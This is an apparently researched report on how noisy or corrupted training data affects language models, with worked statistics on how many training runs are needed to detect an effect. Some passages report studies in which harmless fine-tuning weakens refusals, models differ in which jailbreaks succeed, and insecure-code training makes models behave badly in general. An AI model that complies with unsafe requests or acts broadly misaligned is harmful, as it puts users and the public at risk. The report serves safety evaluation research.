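Fine-tuning on clean, harmless data can make a model more willing to help with unsafe requests. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two general instruction datasets without safety-related questions. They repeated each run with five random seeds and measured harmfulness as the share of 440 unsafe requests that the model fulfilled. Harmfulness rose substantially in every case.

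How far the score rose depended on the seed. After four passes through one dataset, the Llama model scored as low as 0.73 with one seed and as high as 0.82 with another. Sampling contributed to this gap, because the models picked their answers partly at random. But even if every answer were an independent draw, five repeated tests of one model would typically span only about 0.05, so differences between the trained models probably account for some of the gap. The size of the gap is also partly luck, because this was the most extreme case that Fraser and colleagues found.

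The new content in the human-written answers seems to cause most of the increase in harmfulness. When Fraser and colleagues replaced those answers with ones the Llama model had generated itself, the same procedure raised harmfulness far less. For one of the datasets, the first pass lowered it slightly.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples could severely weaken refusals, even when the examples were picked at random. Accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. Their measurements suggest that the model still detects harmful requests after fine-tuning, but its last layers no longer turn this into a refusal.

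The company therefore needs a clean control. If it compared its noisy model with the original model, it would blame the 100 wrong answers for damage that may have come from training on the 9,900 right ones.

One run of each kind may still mislead. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested whether training on insecure computer code makes models behave badly in general. They fine-tuned 12 open models with two seeds each and used models fine-tuned on secure code as controls. Two of the 12 became significantly worse with both seeds, and three others with only one. A study with a single seed could have found a significant effect in any of those three or missed it, depending on the seed.

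### Which requests a model refuses

Two models can refuse equally often but refuse different requests. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how much this depends on the random seed in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past a model's refusals. For each of 25 pretraining datasets, they took three models with a billion weights each that differed in the pretraining seed. They then fine-tuned every model twice on the same data, including safety data, and changed only the order of the examples, which gave 150 fine-tuned models.

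Every model answered each of 3,212 test prompts 20 times, and an automatic judge labelled the refusals. Chang and colleagues correlated the rates at which two models failed to refuse each prompt, correcting for the limited number of answers. A correlation of 1 means that the two models' failure rates vary from prompt to prompt in the same pattern.

| What differs between the two models | Average correlation |
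|---|---|
| Fine-tuning seed | 0.984 |
| Pretraining seed | 0.811 |
| Pretraining data and seed | 0.779 |

Most of the fall comes from repeating the pretraining, and changing the data as well adds little. The order was the same for all 25 datasets.

Reusing the pretraining seed makes fine-tuned models only slightly more alike. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the models twice more with its original seed, starting from identical weights. After fine-tuning, models from these three runs correlated at 0.844 on average. For the same dataset, the figure was 0.814 with different pretraining seeds and 0.985 with a shared pretrained model. The reruns differed only in rounding and, for some pairs, in hardware and software. Summers and Dinneen found the same instability when they changed one weight, but here it affects which requests a model refuses.

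The average rate of failed refusals follows a different pattern, because a shift that affects all prompts equally does not change a correlation. The pretraining data explained 49% of the variance in the average rate, the pretraining run 32% and the fine-tuning seed 19%. These shares are uncertain. The 95% interval for the pretraining data, for example, runs from 12% to 70%.

The figure of 0.984 suggests that the effects of fine-tuning noise should be easy to detect in which prompts a model refuses, because clean and noisy models that start from the same pretrained model should agree closely on them. The average rate is less steady. Chang and colleagues report that a single model's rate typically lies 3.4 points from the average for its pretraining data. If the 32% and 19% shares apply to that figure, the fine-tuning seed alone accounts for about 2 points.

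These results call for caution because the models are small and the judge missed many refusals. The judge put the average failure rate at 53%, which an audit reduced to 28%. In human labels for four of the models, those with the same pretraining run still agreed more with each other. Chang and colleagues note that in studies of BERT on ordinary tasks, changing the fine-tuning seed caused more disagreement than changing the pretraining seed, so the pattern may be particular to refusals or to this kind of model.

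### Randomness in the answers

A fixed model that samples its answers can also respond differently to the same prompt each time. The temperature setting controls how random the sampling is, and at temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token.

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four models with 7 to 12 billion weights on 876 harmful requests without further training, using five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got different decisions (refusal, partial help or full help) across these settings. At temperature 0, decisions still varied for 5% to 12% of requests, which Larsen attributes to rounding and inconsistent labels from the judge.

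More answers from the same model reduce this randomness but not the randomness of training. If n models each answer every prompt k times, the variance of their average score is

$$\text{Var}(\bar{x}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_{\text{train}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{sample}}^2}{k}\right)$$

where σ_train is the standard deviation between trained models and σ_sample is the standard deviation between repeated tests of one model. Suppose both are 2 points. One model tested once then has a standard error of 2.8 points, and testing it 20 times lowers this only to 2.0. Five models tested once each bring it down to 1.3.

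### A test for an effect of noise

The company can now run a proper test. It fine-tunes five models on the corrected data and five on the noisy data, all from the same pretrained model and each with its own seed. Each noisy run should also get a fresh random set of 100 errors, or the result may depend on one particular set. The company asks every model the same dangerous requests, several times each, and records the percentage refused. Suppose the results are:

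- clean: 88, 91, 90, 93, 88 (mean 90, variance 4.5)
- noisy: 88, 90, 85, 89, 88 (mean 88, variance 3.5)

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, recommend Welch's t-test for such comparisons. It divides the difference between the means by the standard error of that difference:

$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{clean}} - \bar{x}_{\text{noisy}}}{\sqrt{s_{\text{clean}}^2/n + s_{\text{noisy}}^2/n}} = \frac{2}{\sqrt{0.9 + 0.7}} \approx 1.6$$

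With this many runs, t would have to exceed about 2.3 to be significant at the 5% level. The company therefore hasn't shown either that the errors matter or that they are harmless. The 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from −0.9 to 4.9 points, so a loss of four points remains possible.

Before training anything, the company can work out how many runs it needs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos give the standard formula for a 90% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the 5% level:

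$$n \gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

where σ is the run-to-run standard deviation and n is the number of runs in each group. The formula is slightly optimistic for small groups, because it treats σ as known. The table allows for this and assumes that σ is 2 points.

| Runs in each group | Smallest difference detected 90% of the time |
|---|---|
| 3 | 7.2 points |
| 5 | 4.7 points |
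| 10 | 3.1 points |
| 20 | 2.1 points |
| 85 | 1.0 point |

The number of runs needed to detect an effect grows quickly as the effect gets smaller. The earlier estimate was that scattered errors at a rate of 1% would lower accuracy by less than 0.2 points. If accuracy varies by 0.5 points between runs, detecting a loss of 0.2 points takes about 130 runs in each group. A corruption experiment with only one model at each noise rate can't establish an effect that small.

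Large effects can be detected with far fewer runs. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) needed only three runs of each of two training methods, because their results differed by 7 to 12 times the standard deviation between seeds. In an intermediate case, *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) found no significant difference between training methods with five seeds in one environment, but a clear one with fifteen. Its simulation estimated that five seeds had only a 33% chance of detecting a 1.5-fold difference, compared with 84% for fifteen.

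A statistically significant result from a few runs can also be false. Colas and colleagues compared two sets of five runs in a reinforcement learning task and got a p-value of 0.031, although both sets came from the same algorithm. A few runs also give a poor estimate of σ. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated it at 4.4 points from three runs, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. Colas and colleagues advise at least 20 pilot runs to estimate σ, more runs than the formula requires, and a significance threshold stricter than 5%.

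The company can learn more from its ten models by comparing them prompt by prompt, as Chang and colleagues did. If the noise changes which requests the assistant refuses, refusals should correlate more strongly between two clean models or two noisy models than between a clean model and a noisy one. Ten models can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways. If the noise has no effect, the probability that the division into clean and noisy models separates them more sharply than the other 125 do is 1/126, or about 0.8%.

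## Experiments that corrupt training text and answers

Researchers measure the effect of noise directly by corrupting a known share of a clean dataset, training a model on it and comparing that model with one trained on the clean version. Most of these experiments use only one training run at each noise rate, so small differences in score may be run-to-run variance. Some differences, though, are far larger than those between repeated runs on clean data.

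### Typos, grammar errors and wrong answers

The experiments in *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cover three tasks: labelling reviews as positive or negative, answering questions about a passage, and translating English into French. The models are GPT-2 with 124 million weights, Qwen2 with 0.5 billion and Llama-2 with 7 billion. Each learned from 10,000 examples (20,000 for translation), of which 20%, 30% or 40% contained one kind of noise:

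- **Wrong targets:** the opposite label for a review, an answer taken from another question, or an unrelated French sentence.
- **Typos:** one changed character in about 10% of the prompt's words.
- **Grammar errors:** swaps such as "is" for "are" or "a" for "an" in about 15% of the prompt's words.

The scores below are out of 100. They give accuracy for reviews and overlap with the reference text for the other two tasks.

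| Task and model | Clean | Wrong targets, 20% | Wrong targets, 30% | Wrong targets, 40% | Typos, 40% | Grammar errors, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 | 90.9 | 91.4 |
| Reviews, Qwen2 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| Reviews, Llama-2 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 94.1 | 93.8 |
| Questions, GPT-2 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 32.6 | 31.6 | 44.0 | 35.7 |
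| Questions, Qwen2 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 | 69.6 | 70.6 |
| Questions, Llama-2 | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 | 83.7 | 86.5 |
| Translation, GPT-2 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Translation, Qwen2 | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 42.7 | 44.5 | 44.2 |
| Translation, Llama-2 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 50.4 | 52.0 | 52.7 |

With 40% of the review labels flipped, Qwen2's accuracy fell from 94.4% to 57.7%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The same rate of typos or grammar errors left it above 94%. Those errors are only in the prompts, which the model doesn't learn to reproduce. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Translate*, likewise found that corrupted target sentences did much more damage than corrupted source sentences.

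The paper also concludes that typos mostly improved the scores, but its own results don't support this. Across all models, tasks and noise rates, the model trained with typos beat the clean one in only 12 of 27 comparisons. For grammar errors the count was 16 of 27. The largest gain, GPT-2's jump to 44.0 on questions, came after small losses at 20% and 30%, so it is probably an accident of that run. (Other experiments, in the next section, do find that perturbed instructions can improve scores.)

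Wrong targets did surprisingly little harm to translation. Qwen2 and Llama-2 lost only about two points when 40% of the French sentences were unrelated to the English. This fits the theory that errors do less damage when they are scattered over many wrong answers, but scatter can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2 lost 18 points on question answering, where the wrong answers were also scattered.

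### Noise that makes training unpredictable

Some of the scores don't fall steadily as the noise increases. Llama-2 scored 79.0, 52.2 and 73.9 on questions at noise rates of 20%, 30% and 40%, and on reviews it did better with 30% of the labels flipped than with none. Run-to-run variance is the likely cause. The paper repeated one condition, Llama-2 on reviews with 40% flipped labels, with three more seeds:

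| Seed | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with 40% flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.5 | 95.7 |
| 22 | 94.5 | 83.5 |
| 7 | 94.0 | 27.2 |

The flipped-label formula may explain why the noisy runs vary so much. At a flip rate of 40%, a true probability of 0.95 becomes 0.59, so the right answer is only slightly more likely than the wrong one, and small random differences in training can make the model favour the wrong one.

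With the original run included, the four noisy models average 73 and the four clean ones average 94. The 21-point gap isn't statistically significant in Welch's t-test (t is about 1.4 and would have to exceed 3.2) because the noisy runs differ so much from one another. The noise clearly made the result less predictable, but four runs are too few to establish how much it lowers accuracy on average. A company that estimates run-to-run variance from clean models alone may plan too few noisy runs, at least at high noise rates.

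The flipped labels in the main results may not have been random either. In a side experiment, GPT-2 scored 82.3, a drop of 9 points, when 40% of the labels, chosen at random, were wrong. It scored 75.5, a drop of 16 points, when the flipped labels belonged to examples selected for their influence on the model. The main results also report 75.5 for GPT-2. If the main experiments used selected flips throughout, they overstate the damage from random ones.

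### Changes inside the noisy models

In each layer of a language model, attention determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* compared the layers of models fine-tuned on clean and noisy data and found that attention changed little. Wrong targets changed it most, but the ranking of the tokens that received the most attention stayed nearly the same.

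The internal representations changed much more, mainly in the later layers. The early layers of clean and noisy models remained very similar. The later layers also generally held most of the information about the task. To measure this for the reviews, the researchers trained a simple classifier on each layer's output. For the other two tasks, they converted each layer's output into token predictions and checked how highly the right token ranked.

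CKA measures how similarly two models arrange the same test examples, with 1 meaning an identical arrangement. Clean models with different seeds scored at least 0.89 when compared with each other. Noisy models scored between 0.11 and 0.42 when compared with clean ones, so the seed can't account for the change.

Representations shifted even where the answers stayed the same. In the final layer of Qwen2, after training with 40% flipped labels, the similarity was 0.26 for reviews whose predicted label had changed and 0.61 for the rest. Accuracy therefore does not capture every change that noise makes to a model. The experiments tested each model only on the task it had learned, so it is unknown whether the changes that accuracy misses affect any other behaviour.

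### Corrupted answers that follow a rule

Scaria, Kennedy and Subramani (2025), in *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-tuning Data Contamination*, fine-tuned 23 models with 270 million to 4 billion weights on about 11,000 questions and answers. They corrupted at least 25% of the answers in one of four ways. Three of these produce consistent errors: reversing the answer's letters, reversing the order of its words, and contradicting what the question asked for. The fourth gives each question the answer to another question, which is close to random noise.

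Making 25% of the training answers irrelevant did no visible damage to the models' accuracy, which was about 80%, compared with an average of 81% for the same models before any fine-tuning. This comparison isn't a clean control, since fine-tuning on the correct data might also have changed the score. But when 25% of the training answers were written backwards, the models wrote nearly all their answers backwards.

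This seems to contradict the rule that a model produces the more common target. The explanation may be that a model chooses its answer one token at a time, and normal answers begin in many different ways. If most reversed answers begin with the same few tokens, such as a full stop, one of those tokens can be the most likely first token even though reversed answers are less common. The model then continues in reverse. Scaria and colleagues did not test this explanation.

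Scaria and colleagues turned the reversed answers back around before marking them. With reversed words, about 45% were correct at a noise rate of 25%. Almost none were correct with reversed letters, so those models had learned to write backwards but mostly produced nonsense. The researchers also found that larger, more capable models picked up the irrelevant and contradictory answers more readily.

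### LoRA and full fine-tuning

The 2024 study by Kim, Kim and Lee found that LoRA generally resisted label noise better than full fine-tuning, but that it also had a drawback. According to *Weed Out, Then Harvest* (2025), LoRA's limited capacity makes it harder to learn from the clean examples. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* found no advantage for LoRA in its one direct comparison. With 40% of the review labels flipped, GPT-2 scored 73.9 with LoRA and 75.5 with full fine-tuning.

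Steele (2026), in *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise*, offers a theory of why LoRA might help. For a weight matrix with d rows and k columns, the product of LoRA's two thin matrices has r(d + k − r) numbers that can vary independently. The rank r is the width of the thin matrices. Steele proves that the adapter can't fit every possible set of labels once the number of examples n satisfies

$$n > r(d+k-r)$$

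For a rank of 8 and a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a common size in models with 7 billion weights, the limit is 65,472 examples. The company has only 10,000, so the theorem doesn't rule out the adapter memorising all of them, including the 100 wrong ones. Developers also usually attach adapters to many matrices, which adds capacity. Limited capacity is therefore a poor explanation for robustness on small datasets.

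Steele's second result concerns the best choice of rank. A low rank misses part of the real pattern, and a high rank fits more of the noise. With noise rate η, the best rank is proportional to

$$\left(\frac{n}{d(1+\eta)}\right)^{1/(2\alpha+1)}$$

where α describes how easily a low-rank change can capture the task. Steele puts α between 1 and 2 for typical language and image tasks. With α = 1, a noise rate of 40% lowers the best rank by 11%, and a rate of 1% lowers it by only 0.3%. A developer who expects 1% of the answers to be wrong has almost no reason to change the rank.

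The third result may be more relevant. Under simplifying assumptions, including that the weights stay close to their starting values, the time before a LoRA model begins to memorise wrong labels grows with log(1/η), where η is the noise rate. That time is five times as long at 1% noise as at 40%, so a short fine-tuning run might end before the model memorises rare errors. However, Liu and Lu's networks memorised wrong labels sooner than right ones.

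Steele also uses rank to find wrong labels, by training a low-rank and a high-rank adapter on the same data and flagging the examples that only the high-rank one fits. On a dataset of news articles, this method's F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are correct, was 91%. This is some evidence that rank does affect memorisation in practice. LoRA may help when a large share of the labels is wrong, but there is little reason to expect a noticeable benefit when only 1% are.

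### Random tokens in pretraining data

Pretraining experiments have tested lower noise rates. Ru and colleagues found that 5% random tokens in the training text raised a small GPT-2 model's loss on clean text by 0.2%. They also trained models with 1% and 20% random tokens, and at 20% the loss rose by only about 1%. Part of that rise comes from seeing less clean text, because the noise replaced some of it and all the models trained for the same number of steps.

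They added the noise as separate stretches of gibberish. If no prompt occurs in both the gibberish and the clean text, the total loss splits into two parts:

$$L_{\text{total}} = \alpha L_{\text{noise}} + (1-\alpha)L_{\text{clean}}$$

where α is the share of noise. A model could lower the first part by giving up some accuracy on clean text, but random tokens contain almost nothing to learn, so the trade rarely pays. In the experiment, the loss on the noise indeed fell very slowly.

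Ru and colleagues tested for effects on later tasks by freezing the models and training small classifiers on their internal features. A linear classifier averaged 71.2% on four tasks with the clean model and 71.3%, 71.1% and 71.3% with the models trained on 1%, 5% and 20% noise. The paper reports a 1.5% drop for another model, whose noise came mostly from a narrow band of the vocabulary. That model averaged 69.8% with the linear classifier, and the drop disappeared with a two-layer classifier. *Impact of Noisy Supervision in Foundation Model Learning* (2024) reports that slight label noise in the pretraining of image models helped on data similar to the training data and hurt on unfamiliar data. Both effects shrank after fine-tuning with LoRA.

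Random tokens can do much more harm when they interrupt real documents. Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, trained models with 480 million to 5.2 billion weights and counted how often training diverged, meaning that the loss rose sharply and stayed high. They used 20 seeds for each condition. No clean run diverged, but noisy runs did, and more often under these conditions:

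- The noise consisted of only a few different tokens. It made little difference which tokens these were.
- The noise tokens came between the words of a document instead of replacing them.
- The noise rate was higher.
- The model had more layers. Making the layers wider had little effect.

A model with 35 layers and 2.5 billion weights diverged in three of 20 runs (15%) with 5% noise. This result alone could be chance, but it fits the trend across depths and noise rates. Zhang and colleagues explain that Ru and colleagues saw no divergence because they drew their noise from the whole vocabulary. Using a 12-layer model and keeping gibberish apart from real text would also have made divergence less likely.

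In the runs that diverged, the raw attention scores had grown unusually large. QK-layernorm, a common technique that rescales the quantities attention compares, prevented every divergence in a model with 540 million weights, even at 70% noise, where all 20 runs had diverged without it. These results come from pretraining, which starts from random weights, so they are weak evidence that a few errors could destabilise fine-tuning.

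### Random targets after real text

Liu and Jin (2026), in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, kept the prompts clean and replaced some of the next-token targets with tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. This setup is closer to fine-tuning on wrong answers, because right and wrong targets now follow the same text. GPT-2's loss on clean text rose from 2.87 to 3.65 at the highest noise rate, where half the targets were random. Liu and Jin call the model remarkably resilient.

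The theory of random labels predicts nearly all of this rise. If a share e of the targets is random, a model that fits the data perfectly multiplies the probability of each plausible token by about 1 − e, which raises the loss by −ln(1 − e).

| Share of random targets | Predicted rise in loss | Measured rise |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 23% | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| 33% | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.79 |

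The models in the table all trained for the same number of steps, so those with noisier data had fewer correct targets to train on. When Liu and Jin trained longer to make up for this, the rise at 50% was 0.72, almost exactly the predicted value.

GPT-2 had therefore lost very little of its knowledge of language and had mainly learned how often a token is random. Its text should barely change if it always picks the most likely token, but it should reproduce the noise if it samples. At a rate of 9%, about one token in 11 would be random, which would ruin most replies even though the loss rose by only 0.11. At 1%, a reply of 100 tokens would contain one random token on average.

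Liu and Jin also checked whether random errors cancel in the gradient. In an untrained GPT-2, the gradients of two clean examples had an average cosine similarity of 0.52, compared with 0.001 for two corrupted ones. In batches of eight examples at 50% noise, the clean gradients added up to a length of 7.9 and the corrupted ones to 2.1. These results support the argument that random errors mostly cancel, although clean gradients are probably less similar in a model that has already learned the basics of language. When half the targets were random, training failed until Liu and Jin made the batches 12 times larger.

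### The same noise in image models

Liu and Jin gave wrong class labels to two kinds of image model. One was a classifier, which names the object in a picture. The other was a diffusion model, which generates a picture of a requested class by gradually removing noise from a random image. To score the generator, they used a separate classifier to check whether each picture showed the requested class. These are the results for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes:

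| Share of wrong labels | Classifier accuracy | Generated pictures of the requested class | Expected if the generator copies the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.3% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| 9% | 95.1% | 84.2% | 85.5% |
| 23% | 90.2% | 69.9% | 72.4% |
| 33% | 89.2% | 57.9% | 62.7% |
| 50% | 85.4% | 40.6% | 47.0% |

Liu and Jin attribute the difference to how much information the model receives. A generator must produce a whole picture from a single label, while a classifier has the whole picture as input and only outputs a label.

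The last column suggests a simpler explanation for most of the gap, which is that the generator copies the errors in its training labels. If 9% of the pictures labelled "cat" show something else, a generator that learns the data faithfully will show something else 9% of the time when asked for a cat. A classifier gives only its most likely answer, so the same errors don't appear in its output. The generated pictures looked about as realistic as before. On a harder dataset with 100 classes, copying accounts for only about half of the loss at 9% noise, so the generator must have had other problems.

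*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* tested its models by always choosing the most likely next token, so its scores may understate how much noise would damage a chatbot that samples its tokens.

Dataset size also mattered. On the full ImageNet dataset of 1.28 million images, a classifier trained with 50% wrong labels lost less than three points under a fixed training budget. On subsets with 10 or 100 of the 1,000 classes, classifiers lost about 12 and 19 points, even with extra training.

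Liu and Jin then made the errors consistent by always replacing the correct label with the next class. Consistent errors did more harm when there were few correct examples to outweigh them. With 50% of labels wrong, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 40.7%, compared with 85.4% for random errors. With 9% wrong, accuracy stayed at about 94%, because correct labels still outnumbered wrong ones ten to one in every class.

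### Noise rates near 1%

The pretraining runs by Ru and colleagues are the only experiments here with a noise rate as low as the company's 1%, and they used a model with 124 million weights. The lowest rate Zhang and colleagues tested was 5%, and the lowest Liu and Jin tested was 9%. The fine-tuning experiments start at 20% or 25%, so any estimate for 1% wrong answers in fine-tuning is an extrapolation. The random-target formula suggests that loss would rise by about 0.01, which few evaluations would detect.

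It is also unclear how these results carry over to current large models. The largest model in the fine-tuning experiments has 7 billion weights and dates from 2023. The effect of size also varies. With 40% wrong targets in *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, Llama-2's performance fell less than that of the two smaller models on reviews and translation, but more than GPT-2's on questions. In experiments by Scaria and colleagues, larger models learned wrong content more readily. In pretraining, deeper models diverged more often. Current models also go through reinforcement learning, where a wrong reference answer can affect many attempts at once.

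These experiments mostly measured loss or accuracy on ordinary tasks. They did not test whether random errors make a model less honest or less likely to refuse dangerous requests. Artificial noise may also do less harm than real errors. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites work by Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022), who found that BERT tolerated artificial label noise but did much worse with realistic errors that depended on the content.

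## Experiments in which noise improves the model

Some researchers corrupt fine-tuning data on purpose and report that the model gets better. The experiments in this section corrupt the input and leave the answer intact, so they give the company no reason to keep its 100 wrong answers. (Random rewards can also raise scores, but that is a matter of how reinforcement learning works.)

"Better" can mean three things here. The model may score higher on clean questions, lose less accuracy when a question contains typos or missing words, or write in a style that judges prefer without knowing more or reasoning any better.

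### Random numbers added to the embeddings

The best-known method is NEFTune, which Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *NEFTune*, introduced as a small change to supervised fine-tuning. Each training step works like this:

1. The program converts the L tokens of an example into embeddings of d numbers each.
2. It draws a random number between −1 and 1 for each of these L × d numbers.
3. It scales the random numbers down and adds them to the embeddings.
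4. The model predicts the answer from the altered embeddings, and the program updates the weights as usual, using the original answer as the target.

The third step is

$$X' = X + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{Ld}}\,\epsilon$$

where X stands for the embeddings, ε for the random numbers and α for the strength of the noise. The square of a random number between −1 and 1 averages 1/3, so the total length of the added noise is about α/√3 for short and long examples alike. With α = 5, 100 tokens and 4,096 numbers per token, no number changes by more than 5/640, or about 0.008. The program draws new noise at every step and adds none once the model is in use.

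This noise roughly fits Bishop's theory of regularisation, and it changes the input much less than a typo does. In a sample of the training data, Jain and colleagues found that the token nearest to each altered embedding was always the original one at the strengths they used (α up to 15).

Jain, Chiang and colleagues measured conversation quality with AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares the new model's answers to 805 prompts with those of an older OpenAI model. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the new model. For Llama-2 with 7 billion weights, fine-tuned on the 52,000 examples of the Alpaca dataset, NEFTune raised the win rate from 29.8% to 64.7%. On three other datasets it added 7.5 to 9.3 points. For the conference version of the paper (2024), they used three seeds and got 29.9% on Alpaca without NEFTune and 65.7% with it. The standard deviations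 were about half a point, so run-to-run variance can't explain the gain.

With noise in the fine-tuning data, the model's accuracy on clean questions from four standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness stayed about the same.

The win rate depended on the strength of the noise, α. In a test with Llama-1 and a different judge, it was 48.5% without noise, 49.7% with α = 1, 62.0% with α = 10 and 0% with α = 100.

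### How far longer answers explain the gain

Models trained with NEFTune wrote much longer answers. On Alpaca the average rose from 375 to 1,062 characters, and both human and machine judges tend to prefer longer answers. Jain and colleagues therefore tried to get long answers from Llama-1 without noise:

| Method | Win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 32.4% | 375 |
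| Standard, with at least 250 tokens forced | 38.6% | 1,111 |
| Standard, with a request for a long and comprehensive answer | 48.0% | 621 |
| NEFTune | 62.0% | 1,058 |

"NEFTune: Noisy Embeddings Improve Instruction Finetuning" concludes that length alone doesn't account for NEFTune's gain. But asking for a long and comprehensive answer recovered more than half of that gain, with answers only about 60% as long as NEFTune's. Forcing a model to write longer answers is a poor test, because a model that has finished its answer can only pad it. The paper's table may also contain copying errors, since the paper gives the same 62.0% for another judge and the same 375 characters for another model.

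The researchers also compared 140 pairs of answers themselves. They preferred the NEFTune answer in 88 pairs and the standard one in 30, and called 22 a draw. This comparison didn't control for length either.

Jain and colleagues suggest that noise reduces overfitting, though they acknowledge that they have no conclusive explanation. Answers in the Alpaca dataset average only 270 characters, and a model that copies the dataset closely will also copy its brevity. Consistent with this, the NEFTune model fitted its training data less well, predicted another dataset slightly better and repeated fewer phrases from the training answers. However, two standard remedies for overfitting, dropout and weight decay, didn't raise the win rate.

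Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) came closer to holding length constant in *Long Is More for Alignment*. They fine-tuned models on 1,000 examples with long answers, so adding NEFTune lengthened Llama-2's answers only from 1,732 to 1,801 characters. Llama-2's win rate rose from 6.0% to 7.9% on a version of AlpacaEval with a much stronger opponent, while two other models gained 0.2 and 0.3 percentage points. With 805 prompts and a win rate near 7%, the choice of prompts alone can make a score uncertain by up to 0.9 points, so only Llama-2's gain is large enough to be interesting, and it comes from a single comparison. Noise may improve answers a little beyond making them longer, but most of the well-known gain on Alpaca is probably a change of style.

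### Replications and later variants

NEFTune's gain on Alpaca was unusually large. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested the method with Llama-2 on seven other datasets. The AlpacaEval win rate rose by 0.6 to 10.1 points on six and fell by 2.6 on the seventh, for an average gain of about 3 points. The average score on 18 standard tasks changed by between −0.7 and +0.8 points. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) likewise describes NEFTune as improving response quality with no gain on standard benchmarks.

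Gains were also smaller when Jain and colleagues trained with a compressed form of LoRA. Llama-2 gained 4 to 10 points, even at the best of three noise strengths. Developers still combine noise with LoRA. *Instruction Finetuning DeepSeek-R1-8B Model Using LoRA and NEFTune* (2026) applied both to finding companies, dates and amounts of money in financial text.

Later variants changed the type of noise. *Understanding and Improving Noisy Embedding Techniques in Instruction Finetuning* (Yadav, 2025) found that bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise works as well as NEFTune's uniform noise when both have the same total length. Yadav's method, SymNoise, trains on two copies of each example, one with the noise added and one with the same noise subtracted, so that the first-order effects of the noise cancel exactly. It raised the win rate on Alpaca to 69.0%. The answers grew longer again, to 1,186 characters,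 and most scores on standard tests moved by less than two points. These experiments used the same older models and kind of judge as NEFTune, so they don't settle the question of style.

Noise deeper in the network has given mixed results. Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, added noise to selected hidden layers and also trained the model to give similar predictions with and without it. The best settings beat ordinary fine-tuning by one or two points on several tests. But the researchers tried many combinations of layers and noise strengths, and the best of many runs will usually beat a single control run by chance. One of the reported improvements is also very small, with a mathematics score rising from 0.05 to 0.17 out of 100.

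*Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) reports that noise in the middle layers sharply lowered accuracy, while noise in the embeddings helped. That noise was adversarial (chosen to raise the loss), so it isn't random in the sense used here.

### Training on corrupted instructions

Corrupting the words themselves is closer to what happens in real data. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) combined three datasets into about 123,000 examples and corrupted 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the instructions. They used six kinds of corruption in equal shares. One removes function words, so that "Translate the sentence into French" becomes "Translate sentence French". The others shuffle, delete, replace, insert or misspell words, each affecting about a quarter of the instruction. They did not change the answers or any text that the instruction referred to.

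The models were Qwen-2.5 with 7 and 72 billion weights and Llama-3.1 with 8 and 70 billion. The tests were MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions), BBH (a set of hard reasoning tasks) and GSM8K (school mathematics). These are scores on clean test questions for three of the models:

| Test and model | 0% corrupted | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Llama 8B | 65.8 | 65.9 | 65.9 | 65.7 | 66.0 |
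| MMLU, Llama 70B | 78.1 | 77.9 | 78.0 | 78.0 | 78.6 |
| BBH, Llama 8B | 63.0 | 66.0 | 62.7 | 62.9 | 66.2 |
| BBH, Llama 70B | 81.8 | 81.4 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 81.7 |
| BBH, Qwen 72B | 83.8 | 83.8 | 83.3 | 83.6 | 83.6 |
| GSM8K, Llama 8B | 58.4 | 58.5 | 58.2 | 57.4 | 58.4 |
| GSM8K, Llama 70B | 82.3 | 82.1 | 80.2 | 81.6 | 82.0 |
| GSM8K, Qwen 72B | 90.0 | 89.9 | 89.9 | 90.3 | 90.2 |

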